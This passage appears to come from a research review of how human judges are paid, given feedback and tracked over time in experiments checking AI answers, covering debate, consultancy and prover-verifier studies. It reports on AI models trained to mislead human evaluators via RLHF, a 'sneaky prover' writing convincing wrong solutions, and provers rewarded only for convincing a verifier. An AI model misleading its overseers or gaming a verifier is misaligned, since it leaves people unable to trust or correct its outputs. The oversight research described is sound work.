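| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.76 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |

The logarithmic and quadratic scoring rules differ most in how they score confident mistakes. A judge who claims certainty and is wrong gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so researchers can't easily base payments on it. The quadratic score is always between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to convert into a bonus, but its penalty for exaggeration is small. A judge who is 80% confident but reports 95% lowers their expected score by about 0.02.

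Paying in proportion to the probability placed on the right answer, a more obvious rule, would reward judges for overstating their confidence. The judge who is 80% confident would expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 from reporting 80% and 0.80 from claiming 100%. Anyone who leaned even slightly towards one option would expect to earn the most by claiming certainty.

### A score that charges for extra rounds

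Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic rule for their debates and added a charge for length:

Judge's score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who stops at once and reports 50% scores −1, and the best possible score is 0. A judge who stops at once with 80% on the correct answer scores −0.32. If two more rounds raise that to 90%, the score improves to −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25.

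The charge for each round exists because an endless debate would let the debaters quote the entire story, and the judge would no longer be at a disadvantage. The scoring rule is still proper, since the judge loses the same amount for each round whatever probability they report at the end.

The charge for another round is also small. A judge who is 80% confident has an expected score of −0.72 and should ask for another round if it is likely to raise that above −0.67, the expected score at about 82% confidence. The charge exceeds the gain from a round that settles the question only when the judge is already more than roughly 99.4% confident. The researchers found that in a third of the mistaken verdicts the judge had ended the debate too early, either after a single round or straight after switching sides. Because the charge is so low, the scoring rule is unlikely to be the main reason. Impatience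 or misplaced confidence seems more plausible.

The judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores. Their scores determined their places on a leaderboard, and the researchers asked everyone to maximise their average score over all their debates. Debaters had leaderboards too, and each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their side. Debaters received no penalty for length, because it would have given those who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

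A leaderboard avoids having to fine anyone an infinite sum, but it can weaken the incentive to report honestly. The scoring rule is proper for judges who want a high average score. A judge who only cares about coming first might gain by exaggerating, since a few bold reports that happen to be right can put them ahead of a more careful rival. Averaging over many debates makes this gamble less attractive. The judges were fairly well calibrated overall but too confident when they gave high probabilities. Competition for rank may have encouraged this, but people are often overconfident without a leaderboard.

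### When claiming certainty always pays

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid real money according to confidence. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human ratings.) They asked ten students of computer science or electronic engineering whether AI-written programs were correct. Each student had ten minutes per program, could run test cases on it, and then chose one of five levels of confidence from 0% to 100% that it was correct. A report of 0% therefore meant a fully confident rejection. The table shows the payments, followed by what a judge would earn on average when their verdict has a 50% or a 75% chance of being right:

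| Confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average at a 50% chance | Average at a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Let *b* be the judge's belief that the verdict is right. Since the judge picks the likelier verdict, *b* is at least one half. The expected payments are:

- Full confidence: 9*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 8*b*
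- 75% confidence: 4*b* + 2(1 − *b*) = 2 + 2*b*
- Unsure: 2

Reporting full confidence earns more on average than reporting 75% confidence whenever *b* is above one sixth, and more than reporting "unsure" whenever *b* is above one eighth, so it is the best choice at any belief above one half. Even a judge with no idea earns more by tossing a coin and claiming to be certain ($5 on average) than by admitting ignorance ($2).

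Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not proper, and they warn readers not to treat the reported confidence as true probabilities. They wanted to discourage judges from choosing 50%, and they had a practical reason to do so, since their analysis counted only reports above 50% as accepting the program and would have counted each "unsure" as a rejection.

A quadratic rule could have kept payments between $1 and $9 and still rewarded honesty. A judge who claimed full confidence would get $9 if right and $1 if wrong, one who claimed 75% confidence would get $8.50 or $4.50, and one who answered "unsure" would get $7 either way. Judges would then earn the most on average by claiming full confidence when they thought their answer was more than 87.5% likely to be right, 75% confidence when they thought it was between 62.5% and 87.5% likely, and "unsure" below that.

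But this version would give judges less reason to check the program. A judge who worked out the answer for certain would earn $9, only $2 more than one who made no attempt and said "unsure". Under the payments that Wen and colleagues used, the difference between certain knowledge and a confident guess is $4. Within a fixed range of payments, a researcher may therefore have to choose between motivating judges more strongly and getting them to report their probabilities more honestly. If the researcher only needs verdicts, motivation may matter more.

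The paper also reports that judges became more confident in wrong verdicts after the model had been trained on a reward designed to resemble human approval. The payments were the same for outputs from before and after this training, so they don't readily explain the increase. But they make the level of confidence hard to interpret, because a judge trying to maximize their pay would have claimed certainty almost every time.

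In the same study, 35 freelancers who judged answers about stories earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Pay depended only on whether the judge chose the right side, so it gave judges no reason to misreport their confidence in that side or to think hard about it.

### Bonuses for beating the AI system

A judge paid ordinary accuracy bonuses can earn a decent amount by accepting everything a fairly reliable AI system produces. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tried to prevent this with bonuses for exceeding accuracy thresholds. Their crowdworkers classified 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, with recommendations from a text classifier that was right on 84% of the reviews. Each worker earned 5 cents per correct decision, plus 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or $1 for accuracy above 95%.

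A participant who copied every recommendation would get 42 reviews right and earn $2.10, with no threshold bonus. Getting 46 right would pay $2.80, and getting 48 right would pay $3.40. Each correct decision beyond the first 42 is therefore worth far more on average, and a participant can only earn this extra money by spotting some of the classifier's mistakes. The bonus also doesn't distort individual decisions, because choosing the likelier label always improves the chance of reaching the threshold.

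Participants can lose their chance at this bonus before they finish. It requires more than 90% accuracy over 50 reviews, so a participant who has made five mistakes can no longer earn it and has only the 5 cents left to work for. Participants would have known this, because they learned after each review whether they were right and saw their accuracy on the screen. In a pilot, people working without help were right on about 87% of beer reviews, which is six or seven mistakes in 50, so many participants probably lost the bonus before the end. A researcher could avoid this by dividing the reviews into blocks, each with its own bonus.

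The researchers used different thresholds for 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. Participants earned 30 cents per correct answer, plus bonuses of $1, $2 and $3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy. The AI system answered 65% of the questions correctly, so participants could earn the first two bonuses by copying its answers and had to outperform it only for the third.

Setting a bonus threshold above the AI system's accuracy requires knowing that accuracy in advance, so a labelling company could use such bonuses only on test items.

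### How people respond to scoring rules

Judges can only follow a scoring rule's incentives if they understand them. During training, Khan and colleagues showed their judges a score calculated with the quadratic rule. Many judges concluded that they could maximise it by giving the most confident answer possible to every question, which the rule is designed to discourage.

A judge could learn this mistake from their own scores. Someone who is 80% confident and reports 80% will be right four times out of five, and each time a higher report would have scored slightly better. The wrong answer that makes overstating confidence a poor policy comes only one time in five. The training questions were also easy. If a judge was right on nearly all of them, reporting the maximum of 95% was close to the best policy, and the judge would have learned a habit that was wrong for the harder questions that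 followed.

Economists have tested scoring rules more directly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied the binarized scoring rule, in which a participant's quadratic score becomes the chance of winning a fixed prize. Economists introduced this rule because the ordinary quadratic rule, paid in money, is proper only for people who are indifferent to risk. A cautious person may misreport their belief, accepting slightly lower average earnings to avoid a very low payment. With a single prize, even a cautious person gets the best chance of winning by reporting honestly.

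Their participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh. The experimenters selected a red or a blue urn at random, told the students the chance that it was the red one, such as eight in ten, and asked them to state that chance. The correct report was thus in front of them. All the students learned that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning $8, but groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. The table shows the percentage of reports that differed from the stated chance:

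| Information about the payment | All reports | Reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Of these, shifted towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5 | 52.8 | 28.3 |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| Short verbal description | 24.5 | 27.8 | 10.8 |
| No details | 21.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 |

(The last column is also a percentage of all reports made when the chance wasn't 50%.)

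Exact information about the incentives nearly doubled the number of false reports. Another group started without this information but saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. The share of false reports in this group rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Participants may misreport because doing so barely lowers their overall chance of winning. When a participant knows that the chance of red is 80% but reports 70%, the chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Overall, it falls only from 84% to 83%. Many people seem willing to accept that small loss for a better chance in the less likely case. Some told the experimenters that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Others probably failed to combine the two chances, since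 the calculator that did so for them reduced misreporting. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who would misreport.

The ordinary quadratic rule had the same problem. In an online version with 60 students in each group, participants who saw the exact incentives gave false reports 39.2% of the time when the stated chance wasn't 50%, compared with 25.6% for those who did not see them. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) later reviewed many such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

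These students moved their reports towards 50%, while the judges in the debate experiment thought they should move theirs away from it. The stakes may explain the difference. Hedging makes sense when a low score can cost $8, but a judge on a fixed wage loses no money when a confident report is wrong. Since misreporting can go in either direction, a researcher can't assume one direction and correct for it afterwards.

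A shift towards 50% would leave most verdicts unchanged, because the judge still favours the same answer, but it would matter more for comparisons of confidence. Danz and colleagues showed this by repeating a well-known study in which students estimated their chance of winning an arithmetic contest against three others. When participants weren't given details of the scoring rule, men rated their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did. When participants saw the exact incentives, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. An experiment on output formats could miss a real difference in judges' confidence in the same way.

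Showing judges the exact incentives could also affect how a researcher counts verdicts. When the students had to work out a probability from coloured balls drawn from the urn, and the true value was clearly above or below 50%, those who saw the exact incentives reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who did not. In an experiment that treats 50% as a rejection, the first group would appear to reject more answers. Khan and colleagues avoided this by not letting judges enter 50%.

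In the debates at New York University, judges choosing a probability saw a bar graph of the score they would get if one answer or the other were correct. The researchers intended the graph to help judges with calibration, but it shows the same kind of numerical detail that misled students in Pittsburgh. It may have done no harm, because the score didn't affect the judges' pay and they had many debates in which to get used to the graph. A small trial with and without the graph would show whether it does.

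Danz and colleagues were uneasy about just hiding the numbers, since incentives are supposed to work because people understand them. They suggested asking for less precise beliefs and using simpler rewards. In a verification experiment, the researcher could pay a fixed sum for a correct verdict and ask for confidence separately, without payment. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complex payment rules with plain unpaid questions in an online experiment. According to a summary on a research blog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the complex rules did not always produce better data, despite their theoretical advantages.

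### Whether bonuses make judges more accurate

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that compared different levels of performance pay, including none. The most common result was that higher pay had no effect on average performance. However, it often helped in judgement tasks where people do better if they try harder, and it usually reduced variation in performance.

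In some checking tasks, judges will find more errors if they spend longer, for example by comparing an extracted detail with its source article or running more tests on a program. Effort helps less when judges lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake, or when the decisive passage is in a story they can't see. A bonus might therefore raise accuracy in a format that shows judges the evidence and do little in one that doesn't. The accuracy gap between the two formats would then depend on the size of the bonus, even though both used the same pay rule.

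The bonus must also be large enough to pay for the extra time that careful reading takes. Suppose an online judge can give a quick verdict in 30 seconds with 65% accuracy, or read carefully for four minutes and reach 80%. If the judge could otherwise earn $15 an hour, the additional three and a half minutes are worth about 88 cents. With a 25-cent bonus for a correct verdict, careful reading raises expected earnings by less than 4 cents, because it adds only 15 percentage points of accuracy. The bonus would have to be almost $6 to make up for the extra time. Judges with an hourly wage don't face this problem because the wage covers the extra minutes, so even a small bonus could give them a reason to use the time well.

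Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, argues that economists rely too heavily on financial incentives, because small payments can displace people's own motivation and very large ones can make them perform worse under pressure. He describes an experiment by Enke and colleagues in Nairobi, in which participants faced problems that commonly produce reasoning errors. With more than a month's pay at stake, they took 40% longer to respond, but their answers improved only marginally or not at all. But he also gives an example in which modest payments substantially reduced the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone.

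The Nairobi result suggests caution about relying on bonuses in experiments that use wrong answers designed to persuade. A bonus that gets judges to reread an argument will probably help them catch an arithmetic slip they skimmed past, but it may not help if the argument misled them by exploiting a common error in reasoning.

The verification experiments provide little evidence about the effect of pay, because each used one pay rule for everyone doing a given task. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the classifier's recommendations and stated confidence were right on 89% of beer reviews, compared with 84% for the classifier and 82% for people working alone. Bonuses may have contributed to the 89%, but the people working alone had them too. Judges paid a fixed hourly wage were right in 84% of the New York debates and 88% of the debates between AI models, so high accuracy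 doesn't require a bonus. To measure the effect of a bonus, a researcher would have to randomly assign judges within each format to flat pay or a bonus.

A bonus that doesn't change judges' average accuracy could still be useful if it reduces variation, and Camerer and Hogarth found that higher pay usually did. If the standard deviation of judges' scores fell from 12 points to 9, a researcher would need about 44% fewer judges to estimate average accuracy with the same precision. In a small experiment, the lower variation might let the researcher detect which format is better when they would otherwise miss it.

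A judge who receives a bonus straight after a verdict learns that the verdict was right, even if the researcher didn't intend to give feedback. The researcher can prevent this by paying all bonuses at the end of the experiment, although a judge who takes part in several sessions will still learn something from each session's total.

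## Telling judges whether they were right

Outcome feedback means telling judges, after they give a verdict, whether it was correct. Judges can use it to become better calibrated. They can also use it to get better at checking answers, to work out what share of the answers is wrong, or to learn incidental signs that give away a wrong answer. Any of these three can raise the reported accuracy, but only better checking is likely to help much with a different AI system.

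### What each kind of feedback can teach

| Feedback | Example | What the judge can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Result after each verdict | "That solution was wrong." | The share of wrong answers, calibration and tells, plus checking skill if the judge can go back and find the mistake |
| Overall accuracy after a session | "You were right on 31 of 40." | Whether their confidence was too high or too low on average |
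| Score after each verdict | "−2.32" | The same as from the result, plus the cost of a confident mistake |
| Explanation of the error | "The division in step 3 is wrong." | Checking skill, and tells if the explanation concerns the AI system's habits |

A judge who averaged 90% confidence and learns that they got 31 of 40 right (78%) knows they were overconfident. They don't know which nine verdicts were wrong, so they can't connect the mistakes with a feature of the answers. Telling judges only their overall accuracy is therefore a fairly safe way to improve their calibration without teaching them tells, but it does little to help them check answers.

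A score after each verdict reveals whether the judge was right, as an immediate bonus does. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who reported 80% confidence sees −0.32 if they were right and −2.32 if they were wrong. An average score over a whole session hides the individual results, but it mixes accuracy with confidence, so a judge with a poor average can't tell whether to read more carefully or report less confidence.

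Explaining judges' mistakes to them is the most direct way to teach checking, but it takes a lot of work. An answer key usually contains only the correct number or option, so somebody has to find where the judge went wrong.

### The New York University debates

Michael and colleagues gave their judges results, scores and some explanations. Their 19 participants were all university employees during the experiment and served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six belonged to the research team, and the last was a master's student with six years' experience of studying Jewish legal reasoning. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions, some with people arguing and some with GPT-4:

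| Format | Available from | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | February | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| Consultancy with a person | June | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| Debate between AI models | July | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with an AI model | July | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

(Calibration error is the average gap between judges' final confidence and their actual accuracy, so 0.11 means 11 percentage points.)

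When people did the arguing, debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), although a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 20 points. When GPT-4 did, there was no significant difference.

After every session, the participants saw the correct answer. The judge then explained on a form why they had got the question right or wrong and how sound their reasoning had been. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, so seeing an answer couldn't directly help a judge with a later question.

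The researchers hoped this feedback would bring play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. But feedback moves judges towards the best reply to the debaters they face, which may not be an equilibrium strategy. If dishonest debaters overlook a strong tactic, judges can settle into habits that this tactic would defeat. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that these oversights might explain part of the high accuracy.

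### Judges' experience differed between formats

Debates between people began four months before consultancies, so the 84% includes debates from the first weeks of the project, while many of the people who judged consultancies had already judged debates. If general practice improves judging, this timing favoured consultancy, and debate's real lead could be larger than ten points. But the timing could also have favoured debate. The judges' practice and feedback before June came from debates, and consultancy requires different skills because no opponent points out what the consultant leaves out. The participants had also had months to practise arguing for wrong answers by the time they became consultants.

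The group of judges changed as people joined or left in spring and summer, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that included each judge's general skill and their relative skill in each format. Its estimates imply that a typical judge would be right in about 86% of debates and 75% of consultancies between people, and the difference was still just significant (p = 0.0487). The model does not account for how much practice the judges had had at the time. Comparing consultancies with only the debates from June onwards would deal with more of the problem, but would leave fewer sessions to analyse.

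The group also held regular feedback meetings, where they reviewed sessions that had gone wrong and discussed how to do better, using only stories that everyone had finished. By the time these meetings became regular, the participants were already experienced with debates between people, so most of the discussion was about consultancy and GPT-4. The meetings are therefore unlikely to explain debate's lead over consultancy, and may have reduced it.

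### Whether the judges improved

Michael and colleagues did not compare judges' early debates with their later ones, so the 84% accuracy does not show that feedback helped. Co-author Sam Bowman said in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from shortly after the paper appeared, that judges reached about 84% towards the later stages, but both his slides and the paper give 84% as the overall accuracy.

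The pilot experiments don't settle the question either. The authors took part in the first pilot in autumn 2022 and used the pilots mainly to choose the rules. For example, they found that debates without questions from the judge often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. The pilots suggest that some of the researchers who later served as judges had practised before the main experiment.

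Some faults persisted despite the feedback, including judges' overconfidence at high probabilities. In debates between people, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. In 38% of the debates judged wrongly, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

One reason may be that each judge received less feedback than the project's length suggests. Dividing 413 sessions among 19 people gives about 22 each, of which only eight were debates between people. If a judge reports 95% confidence in eight debates but has a true accuracy of 88%, the chance that all eight verdicts are right is 0.88⁸, or about 36%. More than a third of such judges would therefore see no sign that they were overconfident.

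Two judges were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half of the group was right at least 90% of the time. Feedback may have helped, but so may talent, luck and the judges' own experience of arguing for wrong answers. Separating the effect of feedback from the others would require randomly assigning some judges to work without it.

### The argument for feedback

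The case for giving judges feedback assumes that organisations using a format such as debate could give their own judges feedback, that what judges learn from questions with known answers will help them with questions nobody can answer, and that learning how an opponent behaves is a proper part of judging. If all three assumptions hold, the accuracy of judges who received feedback is a good estimate of what the format can achieve.

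In real oversight, organisations often can't give judges feedback because they don't have the correct answers. A company that asks an AI system to propose molecules for treating a new disease can't tell the judge the same day whether the proposal was right.

Bowman replied that judges could train extensively on many subjects where people can check the answers, and then move on to a much harder one. This would be expensive, but Bowman did not expect to offer debate to ordinary users. It would be a last resort for checking that an AI system is safe or that some cheaper method of getting truthful answers works, so it might need only a small group of highly trained judges. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, likewise expected debate to require many people, a lot of feedback and the kind of investment that companies already make in training models on human ratings.

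Bowman's plan assumes that skill carries over from easy questions to hard ones, but it may not. On an easy question, a judge might go wrong by skimming past a good argument, and feedback would teach them to read more carefully. On a hard question, the judge might read everything and still be unable to tell which argument is sound. Practice on easy questions wouldn't fix this, and a long run of successes on them might make the judge overconfident.

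Bowman called this kind of transfer "a big open question" and wanted experiments to test it. A researcher can test it by giving judges feedback in one subject and withholding it in a harder one where the researcher also knows the answers. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment saw correct answers only for easy questions, then judged 88% of debates about harder ones correctly. This shows that judges can do well without feedback on the hard questions, but all the judges had the same training, so it doesn't show that the earlier feedback helped.

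Bowman's version of debate also offers some protection if transfer is imperfect. A judge who hasn't seen a fully satisfactory case for either answer can report 50%, even if one debater performed much better. The aim is for confident verdicts to be reliable, even if many debates end without one. This only works if judges recognise when they don't understand a debate well enough to decide it. Bowman estimates that the New York judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

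He also worried about blind spots, errors that people keep making however often someone corrects them. He suspected that a careful judge would learn to avoid any particular fallacy after falling for it a few times, but accepted that debate would be unreliable if this proved false. An audience member objected that debaters trained to win would learn to hide their mistakes in these blind spots. Feedback can't remove a blind spot that the training questions never reveal, so the range of questions and opponents matters as well as the number of corrections.

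The idea that judges should learn their opponent's habits is easiest to defend when the opponent is learning too. In the debates between people, the debaters also saw the judge's final probabilities and considered why they had won or lost. A dishonest debater whose tactic stopped working could try another. GPT-4 could not adapt this way because the researchers used a fixed model with fixed instructions.

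Some of the advice from the feedback meetings would be useful against almost any consultant, such as asking for the text around a quotation or offering a rival account of the story for the consultant to disprove. Other advice suited GPT-4 in particular. Judges could ask it to summarise the whole story, since it might reveal the correct answer even while arguing for the wrong one. They could also be suspicious when it gave few quotations or ones unrelated to its argument, because it was bad at slanting evidence dishonestly. A judge who relied on these weaknesses would be poorly prepared for a model without them.

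Michael and colleagues proposed that people should keep judging as the AI debaters improve and the subjects change, which would give them a chance to update such habits. Carro and colleagues instead had each person judge only one debate, so that nothing learned from one debate could affect another. This prevents judges from specialising, but also from learning anything useful.

### When feedback improves judgement

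Psychologists and linguists have compared people who receive feedback with people who don't, but mostly on tasks far simpler than judging a debate. In the closest of these experiments, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 2025) asked 254 Czech speakers to tell human writing from GPT-4o's. Each participant read 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, chose the one they thought a person had written and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After every pair, participants in one randomly assigned group learned which passage was which and saw their success rate. The others got their results only at the end.

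Participants with immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. The immediate-feedback group's odds of a correct answer also rose by about 5% with each trial, while the other group showed no significant change.

Feedback seems to have worked largely by correcting a mistaken strategy. Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when the human passage was the one they found easier as when it was not. With feedback, the odds were about three times as high, so participants relied on readability less. A few people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, probably because they stuck to a misleading strategy.

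Both groups had about the same average confidence, but only participants with feedback were usually right when they gave the highest rating. Those without feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, falling below 50% accuracy at the top of the scale.

The improvement may not extend to other AI systems. All the AI passages came from one version of GPT-4o with the same instructions, so participants could have learned that model's writing style. Milička and colleagues also asked participants who wrote a passage, not whether it was true, and style is more useful for identifying the writer than for judging truth.

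*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* describes two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom received feedback after every trial of a perceptual task. The feedback made them less biased towards one response and better calibrated, but it had no effect on their ability to distinguish the stimuli, even after seven days of training. The paper concludes that feedback helps people by letting them deliberately change their strategy.

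That conclusion fits the Czech results, where participants began with a false idea about AI writing and feedback gave them a reason to drop it. Judges of long arguments can use many strategies, such as reading the quotations first or asking for more evidence, so they may gain more from feedback than people looking at simple stimuli. The gain probably also depends on the format. If beginners misunderstand how to judge one format but already judge another sensibly, feedback will help them more with the first and could change which format produces more accurate judgments.

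### Learning how many answers are wrong

Judges also learn from feedback how often to expect an error. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people online to decide whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. Half the dots came from the blue end in the first 200 trials, and a tenth did in the next 400. Everyone did the task once with feedback and once without.

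When blue dots became rare, participants called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue if they were getting feedback and more if they were not. Their ability to distinguish the colours barely changed in either case. Participants who had the feedback trials first kept their stricter standard for a while after the feedback stopped. The researchers found a similar pattern with rounded and bumpy shapes.

If judges of AI answers respond in the same way, feedback will make them less likely to reject doubtful answers when errors are rare. Suppose that 20% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones seem doubtful to a judge. If half of all answers are wrong, a doubtful one has a 75% chance of being wrong and the judge should reject it. If only a tenth are wrong, the chance is 25%. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should then accept it, along with everything else:

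| Judge's policy when 10% of answers are wrong | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reject doubtful answers | 78% | 70% |
| Accept everything | 90% | 50% |

Feedback could therefore raise plain accuracy by 12 points even as the judge stops catching errors. Debates over two options avoid this problem.

A researcher can reduce the effect by telling every judge the share of wrong answers at the start. *Confirmation bias* told judges that the model was right most of the time but not always. The model's direct answers were correct 75% of the time, and after talking to it, judges gave those answers an estimated average probability of about 81% of being correct. An exact figure would leave less room for interpretation, and judges with and without feedback would start from the same expectation.

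Some effects of feedback may also fade between sessions. *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently* reports that changes in how readily people gave a particular response did not carry over to the next day, but improvements in their ability to distinguish the stimuli did. It also reports that feedback on a whole block of trials improved this ability without changing how readily people gave either response. The result with 518 adults was different, so the effect of feedback on ability seems to depend on the task and on how people receive the feedback.

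### Calibration, early opinions and bad answer keys

People can become better calibrated with little or no feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants underestimated their performance by an average of 14.5 points before the task and 6.3 points after it. Underconfidence fell significantly in the groups with and without feedback, although the size of the change differed between them (p = 0.039). If an experiment only measures calibration before and after feedback, researchers could therefore credit the feedback with an improvement that practice alone would have produced.

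Forecasting exercises are one way to teach calibration when the answers to the real questions are unknown. Khan and colleagues had judges play a calibration game in which they compared their stated probabilities with the results on unrelated questions, so the feedback couldn't reveal tells in the debates. But all the judges played the game, so the experiment can't show whether better calibration in it carried over to judging.

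Judges who form an opinion early may need more than feedback. Once people have chosen an answer, they tend to give more weight to evidence that agrees with it. Maechler, Donner and Stocker (2024), in *Feedback reduces but does not eliminate confirmation bias*, found that feedback weakened this tendency without removing it. Even after many corrections, a judge might therefore still favour whichever side they lean towards after the opening statements.

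Feedback can also do harm when the answer key is wrong. *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* tested how well people judged small offsets between lines. Biased feedback made their judgements worse whether it came after each trial or after a block of trials, and their performance recovered once the biased feedback stopped.

The debaters in New York considered the official answer completely arguable 10% of the time and more likely wrong than right another 3% of the time. Some judges must therefore have reasoned well and still been told they were wrong. Michael and colleagues reduced this problem by asking judges to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and by explaining how the questions were made. But this also gave judges a reason to learn how question writers think, which would not help them judge questions from ordinary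 users.

Errors that always point in the same direction are more dangerous than occasional bad questions. OpenAI's grading software made such errors because it checked only the final number in a maths solution. If the judges had received feedback based on its grades, those who rejected solutions with flawed reasoning but the right final number would repeatedly have been told they were wrong, and might have stopped checking the reasoning.

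## Learning and fatigue over repeated sessions

Judges change over the course of an experiment even if nobody tells them whether they were right. If they see one format early and another late, some of that change will look like a difference between the formats. At least four things happen to them:

| Change | When it happens | Effect on accuracy | Does it carry over to another AI system's answers? |
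|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the interface | First few trials | Rises, with fewer misclicks and missed time limits | Yes, if the screen stays the same |
| Learning to check | Hours to weeks | Rises | Usually |
| Learning the material's regularities | After enough answers from one source | Rises, but may fall when the source changes | No |
| Tiring | Late in a session, or over weeks of dull work | Usually falls | Yes, until the judge recovers |

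Judges can learn the interface in practice trials. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) gave people four practice pictures with feedback, followed by 20 scored pictures without it. Skill and attention change more slowly, and these changes can cancel out. If a judge's skill grows while their attention fades, their accuracy may stay the same all month.

A judge's behaviour can show tiredness before their accuracy drops. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked how often three annotators repeated the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. The trend was clear for two of the annotators, and their longest runs came in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

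The same check works for True or False verdicts. If a judge accepts a share *p* of the answers and the answers come in random order, each verdict differs from the one before with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so runs of identical verdicts average 1 ÷ [2*p*(1 − *p*)] verdicts. The average is 2 for a judge who accepts half the answers and about 2.4 for one who accepts 70%. Runs that lengthen while the acceptance rate stays the same suggest the judge has stopped reading.

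Time per item is a weaker sign. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) kept the ratings of an unusually fast annotator partly because their pace stayed steady over 60 story pairs. The steady pace shows that the annotator didn't speed up, but they could have been rushing from the start.

### OpenAI's two campaigns

Kirchner and colleagues collected human verdicts on maths solutions in two separate campaigns:

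| | Pilot | Main campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 10 | 75 |
| Time limit per solution | 1 minute | 45 seconds |
| Allocation of solutions | By training round, earliest first | Random |
| Duration | About a month | At most four hours per judge |
| Sneaky prover's solutions | Yes | No |

In the main campaign, judges saw solutions from the model before it was trained as a helpful prover, from the helpful prover after each round of training, and from a version trained only to get the right answer. Each judge got a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from every source. To achieve this, the researchers dropped problems on which a model's attempts were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. They paid judges for completing the work and gave no feedback. They excluded four judges whose accuracy they could not distinguish from chance, and collected 15,983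 verdicts.

As training progressed, judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved far more problems. When the model was trained only for right answers, judges were slower and less accurate on its solutions after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps than on the original model's, especially for problems that the model could not reliably solve.

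The four-hour limit was meant to prevent learning and fatigue, but both could still occur within it. The total comes to about 213 verdicts per judge, or up to two hours and 40 minutes of checking. Random allocation protects better against these effects because it spreads the verdicts judges make when practised or tired across all the models. Kirchner and colleagues say they randomised which judge saw which solution, but they don't specify the order in which each judge saw them.

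The pilot had no such protection. Its judges assessed solutions from the first round of training, then the next round, and so on, and the researchers suspected that learning or fatigue had affected the results. Three published results rest on it:

- Judges' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions started fairly high and fell over the rounds.
- Judges assessed solutions from a helpful prover trained against a verifier as large as itself. The paper describes this prover as strong but hard to check.
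- Judges' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds of "iterative goodharting", in which the prover's only reward was for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct.

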